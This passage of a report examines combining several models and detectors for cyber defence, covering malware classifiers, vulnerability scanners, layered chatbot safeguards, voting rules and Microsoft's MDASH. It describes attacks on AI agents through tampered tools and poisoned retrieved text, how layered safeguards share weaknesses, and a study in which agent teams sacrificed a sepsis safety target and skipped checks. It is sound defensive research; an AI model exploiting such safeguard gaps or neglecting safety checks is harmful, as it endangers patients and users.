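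The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious if at least five products with no known relationship flag it, so products that share one company's engine do not count separately. They label it harmless if no product flags it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that every product still misses would therefore enter the training data as harmless, and the classifier could learn the antivirus industry's shared blind spots. Such blind spots exist at least for a time, since the dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first.

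### Why its errors should differ

A tree-based classifier uses measurements of a file, while a language model reads code or a description of it. The classifier also learned from labelled files, so gaps in the public text that language models share as training data should not affect it. A comment that describes dangerous code as safe might mislead a language model, but it barely changes the measurements that the classifier uses.

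General reasoning can also mislead a language model when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude look for flaws in small JavaScript programs. One program inserted a user's text into a database command, which usually allows an attack called SQL injection. But the function that received the command only printed it and returned an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. Claude reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, while Snyk Code, a conventional static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it), correctly did not report it.

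### Testing for shared misses

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on different representations of the same code find different flaws. They trained one model on source code, one on syntax trees, which show how a program's expressions and statements nest, and one on control-flow graphs, which show the orders in which its steps can run. The source-code model was best at finding buffer overflows and other memory errors. Control-flow graphs helped most with flaws in resource management and timing, and syntax trees helped most with faulty error handling.

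The best of the three small language models had an F1 score of 73 per cent. (F1 combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) A majority vote among the three scored 75 per cent. A third method, which flagged a function if the source-code model did or if both of the others did, scored 78 per cent, but that figure is doubtful. The method keeps every alarm from the source-code model, so it cannot produce fewer false alarms than that model alone. Yet the published figures imply that false alarms fell from about 28 to 23 per cent of safe functions. Because all three models were language models, the study tests the value of different inputs, not of classical detectors.

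*Malformer* (2026) measured how often two neural-network malware detectors were wrong about the same files. One reads a file's raw bytes, and the other, called Malformer, combines image, text, audio and graph versions of the file. The first was wrong on 2.3 per cent of files and the second on 1.7 per cent. Both were wrong on 0.67 per cent, about 17 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

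The byte-reading network was right on 61 per cent of the files that Malformer got wrong, but it was hard to tell which network was right when they disagreed. Choosing correctly every time would have raised accuracy from 98.3 to 99.3 per cent. The best of the four tie-breakers built from Malformer's separate inputs raised it only to 98.5 per cent.

The evidence on software flaws is more mixed. In a test by Tal and colleagues, the best Claude configuration found 81 per cent of the flaws that Snyk Code found. Every configuration found all the command-injection flaws, but none found more than 48 per cent of the missing limits on resource use. However, Snyk ran the test and used Snyk Code's own findings as the answer key, so Snyk Code could not be scored as missing any flaws. In one program, all 25 Claude runs reported a probable flaw that Snyk Code had missed.

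*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a better benchmark of 265 known flaws from real projects. Of the 155 Java flaws, Anthropic's Claude Code found 82 per cent and OpenAI's Codex 64 per cent, while no conventional analyser found more than 15 per cent. The tools based on language models also found most of the flaws that the conventional analysers found, so adding an analyser would have caught few more.

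Part of the overlap arose because both kinds of tool often failed to recognise a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. When the researchers supplied a list of these functions, the share of memory leaks found rose from 6 to 56 per cent for CodeQL, a conventional analyser, and from 80 to 96 per cent for Claude Code. A defender could therefore reduce both tools' misses by supplying such a list, without buying a third tool.

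### Different evidence matters more than different models

The strongest case for adding a narrow detector comes from tests where it examines evidence that the other checker never sees. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, some of them under attack. For each session, they kept the text and a log of system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or use the network. They tested ten detectors, including boosted trees and language models, on each kind of evidence.

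The measure was the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless session, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For attacks in which a tampered tool secretly copied data into a log, the detectors averaged 0.59 using the text and 0.98 using the system calls. For attacks that inserted a misleading reference into retrieved text, they averaged 0.91 using the text and 0.70 using the system calls. Using both kinds of evidence, they averaged at least 0.83 on each of the twelve types of attack.

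The choice between trees and general language models mattered much less. On attack types absent from their training data or examples, boosted trees scored 0.73 to 0.75 from system calls alone, and language models not fine-tuned for the task scored 0.73 to 0.78. Small language models fine-tuned for the task scored 0.88 or more.

The same study shows why independence alone is not enough. A rule-based scanner, which reads the descriptions of an agent's tools before the agent runs, missed 615 of 731 attacks. It flagged 15.9 per cent of the attacks and 16.3 per cent of the sessions in which no attack took effect, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. Boosted trees using both kinds of evidence missed 57 attacks, 49 of which the scanner also missed. That is close to the 48 expected if the two systems' misses were independent, but a checker that flagged sessions at random would look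 just as independent.

Two checkers are no longer independent if one reads the other's report. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to audit along with notes from a static analyser, some of them falsified. When the notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer real flaws than with true notes about the same code. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models checked them against the code. Having one model verify each note separately recovered 12 points, but a second model gained half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant. A defender who wants two independent opinions should therefore record the language model's verdict before showing it the analyser's notes.

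### Three meanings of diversity

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open-weight chatbot, including a guard model (a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests), simple classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity, and a statistical check for unusual text. They distinguished three quantities that people often treat as one.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
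| Shared weak points | Whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when an attacker works on each one separately |
| Shared failures on one input | Whether two safeguards fail on an identical input |
| Failure of the whole system | How often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together |

To look for shared weak points, the researchers first attacked the chatbot in three separate runs with no safeguards. Results from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, largely because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Pairs of safeguards without the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, so safeguards with quite different designs were about as correlated as two runs with no safeguards. The guard model's correlations with the others were close to zero, but mainly because it blocked nearly everything and left few failures to compare.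 These results do not show that the safeguards were independent, only that the test could not separate shared weaknesses from differences in how hard the requests were. Jo and colleagues found the same problem with exam questions.

Four of the seven safeguards let nearly everything through when tested on identical inputs, so they failed on the same attacks. The statistical check was the only safeguard that used no model, but this difference didn't help because the check rarely raised an alarm and stopped only 7 of 800 attacks.

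Without the guard model, the other safeguards also did worse together than their separate test results predicted, letting 57 per cent of attacks succeed instead of 47 per cent. Adding the guard model cut the attack success rate to 2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the guard model alone. But the system refused 83 per cent of a sample of harmless requests with the full set of safeguards, compared with 26 per cent with the guard model alone. Relying on the guard model alone would also be risky, since it let through 19 per cent of attacks of a second kind.

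### A specialist language model at half the cost

Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a compact language model for finding software flaws. It works within MDASH, Microsoft's multi-model system for finding and fixing flaws. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say that the model can handle up to 90 per cent of MDASH's tasks and leave the hardest tenth to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They report a 50 per cent saving over MDASH's previous best combination of three OpenAI models.

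The new model could add some independence. It descends from MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft says it built from scratch, so it should share less ancestry with GPT-5.4 than a smaller OpenAI model would. But dividing the work between the models, which is what saves money, doesn't protect against shared misses. For that, both models must examine the same code. Suppose the new model misses 10 per cent of flaws, GPT-5.4 misses 8 per cent, and their misses are independent. If only the new model examines a piece of code, it still misses 10 per cent. If both examine it, together they miss 0.8 per cent, but the defender pays more than for GPT-5.4 alone.

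Microsoft's published results are evidence that combining the two models is economical. The combination scored 96 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in large programs, when any crash counted as a success, and 86.3 per cent when it had to submit a single answer that matched a known flaw. Neither figure shows how often the two models miss the same flaw. Microsoft could measure this by giving both models a random sample of the tasks that normally go only to the specialist. Outsiders would find this harder because, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* page, the model is available only to verified defenders and only through MDASH.

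### Coverage, drift and upkeep

Narrow detectors can fail completely outside the area they were built for. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that a neural network trained on Windows malware caught no Linux malware with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that static analysers that match patterns cannot find a missing permission check or a flaw in a program's business logic. In a very small test, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that the free rules of Semgrep, a popular analyser, caught none of four known flaws in website plugins, while a language model caught three.

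Detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes, a problem known as drift. A classifier may need only a few clues, and those clues may have little to do with what makes a file harmful. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found that 10 of EMBER's 2,568 measurements were enough to recognise particular malware families. In the Linux tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a simple model separated malware from harmless programs almost perfectly using ten facts from the file header. But 61 per cent of the harmless programs used a format that lets them load anywhere in memory, compared with under 1 per cent of the malware. The model would become much less useful if malware authors adopted that format.

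Retraining on newer files helps only if those files resemble future threats. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) found that tree-based classifiers did much worse on a dataset that differed from their training data. Adding that dataset to the training data made them less accurate on another dataset.

Rule-based tools need people to write new rules and review the alarms. Li and colleagues report that extending one type of code checker often takes more than 100 lines of C. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about one media program, and 76 per cent of a sample of 300 were false.

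An unfamiliar setting can hurt a detector as much as a new kind of attack. When King and colleagues tested their detectors on a different AI agent, the score of a detector that used the same numerical measurements as the boosted trees fell to 0.66. Most of the drop came from one measurement, a count of temporary files that the first agent always created and the second often did not. On the second agent's sessions, boosted trees scored 0.84 and a general language model scored 0.998.

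## How should the verdicts of different models be combined?

A defender with several checkers must decide how many of them have to flag an input before the system blocks it. The best number depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the checkers are wrong about the same inputs.

### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

Suppose three independent checkers each miss 10 per cent of threats and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of safe inputs. If any alarm is enough to block an input, a threat gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of the time. But a safe input gets through only if all three pass it, so false alarms rise to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. If a majority decides, the system misses 2.8 per cent of threats (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) and raises false alarms on 0.7 per cent of safe inputs. If all three must agree to block an input, the system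 misses 27.1 per cent of threats and raises false alarms on 0.01 per cent of safe inputs.

Three checkers that always give the same verdict act as one, so every rule gives 10 per cent misses and 5 per cent false alarms. The table also shows a case in between, where the checkers act as one 40 per cent of the time and independently the rest of the time, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.4.

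| Rule | Independent: misses / false alarms | Correlation 0.4: misses / false alarms | Identical verdicts: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.1% / 14.3% | 4.1% / 10.6% | 10% / 5% |
| Majority | 2.8% / 0.7% | 5.7% / 2.4% | 10% / 5% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% / 0.01% | 20.3% / 2.0% | 10% / 5% |

Correlation between checkers weakens each rule most where that rule is strongest. At a correlation of 0.4, the any-alarm rule misses about 40 times as many threats as it would with independent checkers.

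Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 threats. Independent checkers under the any-alarm rule would miss one threat and raise about 142,000 false alarms. Under a majority rule, they would miss 28 threats and raise about 7,200 false alarms. Under a unanimity rule, they would miss 271 and raise about 125.

The any-alarm rule therefore suits rare threats that could be catastrophic, such as an AI system trying to copy its own weights, provided that a false alarm leads only to a second look. A majority rule suits routine filtering of email or web traffic, where missed threats and false alarms are both a nuisance. Unanimity suits automatic responses that do harm when they are wrong, such as wiping a machine.

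A rule can also give some checkers more weight than others. Grasso and colleagues let their strongest model raise an alarm alone but required the other two to agree before raising one. In the example with independent checkers, that rule would miss 1.9 per cent of threats and raise false alarms on 5.2 per cent of safe inputs.

### What voting rules do in practice

No voting rule can make up for checkers that cannot tell dangerous inputs from safe ones. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a system of four agents, built around Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 flawed samples of Python code and 102 repaired ones. When an alarm from either of the two main agents was enough to flag a sample, the system caught 82.7 per cent of the flawed samples but also flagged 85.0 per cent of the repaired ones. With weighted votes, the figures fell to 37.7 and 35.3 per cent. Weighted voting more than halved the number of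 alarms, but an alarm was still almost no evidence that the code was flawed.

High thresholds can discard correct minority verdicts. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025), ten open-weight models judged flawed and repaired code from the Linux kernel. When seven of the ten had to agree, the panel detected 179 flawed samples, and seven of the models individually detected more. But those models often did so by flagging almost everything. The smaller Llama 3 detected 286 flawed samples but cleared only 17 repaired ones, while the panel cleared 136. Only two of the ten models detected a subtle flaw in how the kernel reads file sizes, so even a threshold of six votes would have missed it.

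A low threshold for rejection helps when the checkers tend to approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. Even this rule missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback because the judges shared the same leniency. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5 per cent, though it rejected about 16 per cent of the valid feedback.

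The same experiment shows why a rule for combining verdicts needs to cover missing ones. Almost a tenth of the judges' verdicts were absent or unusable. When Jain and colleagues used majority votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, their largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Recovering most of the missing verdicts cut it to 4.8 points. The four-vote veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts only objections.

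### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called language inference. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label was treated as the right answer.

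If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging the verdicts of k independent judges divides the variance of their errors by k. A correlation of φ between the judges' errors multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel cancels errors only as well as fewer independent judges would.

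Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five of them together were worth 1.96 on average. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of judges to 1.94.

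Hard items explain only a small part of this. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. This check is not conclusive, because an item that people find easy could still be hard for every model.

These figures may not apply to malware or code review, where correlations may be higher or lower. Many of the items were also ambiguous, and the "right" answer was sometimes only the most popular one. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

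Adding more models did not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on three similar tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how closely it reproduced the spread of human answers.

The effective number of independent checkers therefore depends on what a defender wants from the panel. Under an any-alarm rule, it depends on how often every checker is wrong on the same item. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, about as often as 2.6 independent judges with the same average accuracy would be.

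### Why small panels can still beat a large model

The panel in Kohli's study got 72.0 per cent of one set of inference items right, barely more than the 71.8 per cent for its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On a second set, the panel scored 77.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2. The best single judge also beat the panel on two other tasks, choosing the more likely explanation and choosing the better of two answers.

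An earlier paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. It found that a panel of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. On one set of questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

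The two results are compatible because GPT-4 was a poor judge on this task. It was the weakest of the four models on two of the three question sets, apparently because it brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller than its lead over GPT-4. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on the first set and beat the panel on another set, 0.873 to 0.867.

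Kohli's panel was also more accurate than its average member. On the first inference set, the panel's members were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a defender who doesn't know which model is best at the task, and the best model can change from task to task. A defender with enough labelled threats to identify the best model has less reason to give weaker ones an equal vote.

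Panels can also reduce the effect of one judge's favouritism. When GPT-4 ranked a set of chatbots, it placed another version of GPT-4 second, although people had ranked it fourth. The rankings from Verga and colleagues' panel matched human preferences more closely than those of any single judge.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product labels. The panel was worth only about 2.6 votes but outperformed every individual judge.

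### Weighting the votes

An obvious improvement is to give more weight to checkers that have been more accurate. If the checkers are independent, probability theory gives the weight for each alarm. In the earlier example, a checker raises an alarm on 90 per cent of threats and 5 per cent of safe inputs, so each alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 18. If one input in 1,000 is a threat, three independent alarms raise the probability of a threat to 85 per cent. If the three checkers always agree, their alarms count as one, and the probability is only 1.8 per cent.

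Weighting by accuracy requires inputs with known answers. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) is meant to work without them. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers and estimates how often each judge gives each verdict for each true answer. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, the method assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. When many judges share a mistake, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and underrate a judge that was right.

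Kohli tested both methods and a third that uses the correlations between judges to give redundant judges less weight. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Inference, first set | Inference, second set | Likelier explanation | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
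| Weighted by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Accuracy weighting and Dawid–Skene never closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the performance of a simple majority and that predicted for independent judges. Correlation weighting closed 21 per cent of the gap on the last task but did worse than a simple majority on the third.

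*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a method that models why judges' scores are correlated. The method assumes that a score reflects both the true quality of an answer and hidden influences shared by several judges, such as a preference for long answers. It looks for these influences in the pattern of correlations and tries to separate them from quality. Across 12 test sets, it cut errors by up to 26.8 per cent.

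The method still needs a rule for which hidden factor should be identified as quality, and by default it uses the one that accounts for the most shared variation. If the judges' strongest common tendency were a blind spot, the method could treat that blind spot as quality. A small set of human ratings can guard against this. The method also cannot restore information that none of the judges has.

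Changing which models are on a panel may help more than changing the weights given to their verdicts. Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two judges in panels of the five or seven most accurate with less accurate models whose errors overlapped less. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made them more diverse. Finding the right replacements required items with known answers, so a defender would need a set of labelled threats to do the same.

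### Disagreement as a reason to look closer

A panel of models can act when its members agree and send the remaining cases to a person or a slower, more thorough system. Models can also debate disputed cases, as they do in Microsoft's MDASH.

In Kohli's results, the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the 681 items on which the judges disagreed. A perfect reviewer of those items would have corrected about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have had to examine two thirds of all the items. The reviewer would have missed the other 29 mistakes because the judges were unanimous on them.

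*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example of developers who accepted a faulty code translation and noticed the fault only when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, behaved differently. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit of German health insurers' websites, queues cases for human review when models disagree, but does not close a case just because they agree.

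Correlation between the checkers makes the review queue shorter but less useful. In the earlier example, three independent checkers disagree about 14 per cent of safe inputs. At a correlation of 0.4, they disagree about only 9 per cent, which lowers the cost of review, but the share of threats that all three pass rises from 0.1 to 4.1 per cent. A defender can look for these missed threats by also reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the checkers agree.

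Detecting disagreement can take little computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are according to a second model, which doesn't have to write its own answer. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one 73 per cent of the time. The first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, because models are often confident when they are wrong. The advantage was less consistent on trivia questions, where the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

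### When agents leave the checking to others

Voting rules assume that each checker works as carefully in a group as it would alone. People are often less careful in a group, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in AI agents.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching 95 per cent of cases, and a cost target that made the safety target impossible to meet. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap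 was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, teams again did worse, but these behaviours explained less of the gap.

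A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did adding reviewers, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it.

Part of the drop in checking in the experiment may come from dividing up the work, because each programmer in the team had a narrow assignment. The experiment therefore does not show that the presence of other agents alone makes an agent check less. Every team also consisted of copies of one Claude model, so a mixed team might behave differently. A panel avoids much of the drop in checking if each checker examines the whole input and records its verdict without being told that others will look too. The risk is greater when agents divide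 a large program among themselves, because each may leave it to another to check how the parts fit together.

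## What have multi-model systems achieved in cyber defence?

The most developed multi-model defences search source code for security flaws so that its owners can fix them before attackers find them. A mixture of models suits this work because the system can often test a suspected flaw by running the program. It can collect the possible flaws that every model reports and discard those that the test doesn't confirm, which gives it the low miss rate of the any-alarm rule with fewer false alarms.

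### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real projects, so they knew what the systems should find. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

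The winner was Team Atlanta, whose members included Taesoo Kim of Georgia Tech and many of Kim's current and former students. Its system combined language models with conventional bug-finding tools, including fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast, but random changes rarely get past code that checks an input's format. A language model can read that code and write inputs that pass. When the model flags a possible bug, a crash gives firm evidence that the bug is real.

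In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim explains that conventional tools are also much cheaper for tracing function calls and data flow, because a language model has to read all the code to do the same. Team Atlanta used several language models and ran more than 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through a single OpenAI model. The contest scored whole systems, so its results don't show whether using a variety of models helped the team win.

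### How MDASH finds a flaw

Kim and several teammates then joined Microsoft, where they worked on MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, published in May 2026, describes MDASH's five stages.

1. **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could send harmful input.
2. **Scan.** Specialised agents read the code and report suspected flaws with their evidence. MDASH has more than 100 such agents, many of them looking for one particular type of flaw.
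3. **Validate.** Other agents argue about whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspected flaw.
4. **Remove duplicates.** MDASH merges reports of the same flaw, for example when one patch would fix them all.
5. **Prove.** Where the type of flaw allows it, MDASH writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program to see whether it does.

One of the flaws it found was in the Windows service that negotiates encryption keys for some VPN connections. The service copied a record that pointed to a block of memory, but did not copy the block itself. Two parts of the program then each released the same block, an error that can let an attacker run code on the machine. The relevant code was spread over six files, and the best clue was in one where the programmers had handled the same step correctly. An agent had to compare two distant pieces of code to notice the missing step.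 Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

In the validation stage, one agent plays an attacker and another plays the software's developer, who might object that the behaviour is intended and documented. The system adopts the majority view, but disagreement lowers its confidence in a finding, and later stages check that finding more thoroughly.

That extra checking is useful because a correct minority view can be lost in a debate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent knew something that the others didn't. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

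MDASH uses one strong model for the hardest reasoning, cheaper distilled models for much of the debate, and a second strong model for a separate assessment. The models' assessments may be less independent than they appear, because a distilled model can inherit its teacher's errors, and the earlier version of MDASH that Suleyman and Gallot used as their cost comparison ran on three OpenAI models.

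### How much do several models contribute?

Microsoft reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. The company had never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. But with only 21 flaws in the test, a system that misses 13 per cent of such flaws on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all.

MDASH also helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical. In tests on older versions of two Windows components, it found 96 per cent of the 28 known flaws in one and all 7 in the other. Microsoft attributes part of the first result to a plug-in that builds test files in that component's own log format, using human expertise that the models did not have to supply.

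The most widely quoted result comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. In the usual version, a system receives the faulty code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. MDASH succeeded on 88.45 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.1 per cent for the next entry. Anthropic's Claude Mythos achieved the 83.1 per cent in April, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

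Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, while MDASH used generally available models. Microsoft concludes that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". The harness is the software that assigns tasks to the models, gives them tools and checks their results. But the two entries differed in their models, their harnesses and possibly their budgets, so the five-point gap does not measure the benefit of using several models. To measure that, Microsoft would have to run MDASH on the same budget with one strong model in every role.

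Microsoft also argues that a single-model system would tend to miss flaws like the one in the VPN service, because finding them takes several steps and comparisons across files. But a single model could do all of this inside MDASH. Kim's own figures suggest that specialised instructions help. A general model without them finds more than half of all the bugs, mostly shallow ones, while the specialised agents find particular types that it would miss.

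Others have made the same case that the harness matters by running ordinary models in a better one. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes reproducing Mythos-style discoveries with commercial models and an open-source framework. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* found that the harness affected results more than the model did. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind Mythos's best-known discoveries, though AISLE has a commercial interest in the view that the system matters most.

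Higher spending could also explain good results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* suggests that part of the rise in discoveries after Mythos appeared may have come from a sharp increase in spending on the search. Spending could likewise account for some of the results of any system that runs more than 100 agents.

### CyberGym since May 2026

CyberGym no longer distinguishes well between the leading systems. When it appeared in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20 per cent of its tasks. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a score of 95.95 per cent for MDASH with its own MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4, and in August TrendAI's AESIR took first place with 97 per cent (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*). TrendAI led the previous leader by nearly four points, but that would put the previous leader at about 93 per cent, below Microsoft's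 July figure, so the companies were probably not all counting successes in the same way.

depthfirst, which also sells security tools, thinks the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. Some of the remaining failures come from faulty task descriptions or from inputs that trigger a different bug. Microsoft found similar problems in May. When MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82 per cent of the cases had vague descriptions that named no file or function. Adding another developer's model would do little about a bad description.

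A newer benchmark, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), tests how well systems find and patch flaws. On 5 November a model called Wonder led with 80.4 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0 and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9. A defender who combined the last two could solve anywhere from 78 per cent of the tasks, if both models fail on the same ones, to all of them, if the models never fail on the same task. Results for each task would show where the pair falls in that range.

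### Hunting with one model and judging with another

Some companies already use models from several AI developers on their own code. Guillardoy and Nickels (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, describe how Okta, which makes login software, scanned millions of lines of code with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to look for flaws and another to judge the findings. Cloudflare expects the second model to be an unbiased critic because it has different parameters and training data. This is optimistic, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

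Cloudflare's own counts do not isolate the second model's contribution. The hunting system produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 passed internal checks that ran on the same model. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. The judging system then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were misdirected or low-risk, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. Cloudflare could measure the second model's contribution by having the first model judge the same findings and comparing what each rejected.

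Giving the hunting agents more background on each project had a clearer effect, cutting the share of candidates rejected in the first check from 40 to 11 per cent. Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, a conventional analyser, to the system, but this had no effect because the agents never used it in a month of runs. They read the code and ran it themselves instead.

### Three models and one shared finding

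In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison in which models from three developers found almost entirely different flaws. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), Echo used the same harness to run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three widely used open-source projects. The models produced 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and documented behaviour.

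| Found by | Potential issues |
|---|---|
| One model only | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

These counts imply that each model found about 48 of the 121 issues on average. A defender who used only one of the models would have missed 84 per cent of what another found, and a defender who used two would still have missed 70 per cent of what the third found.

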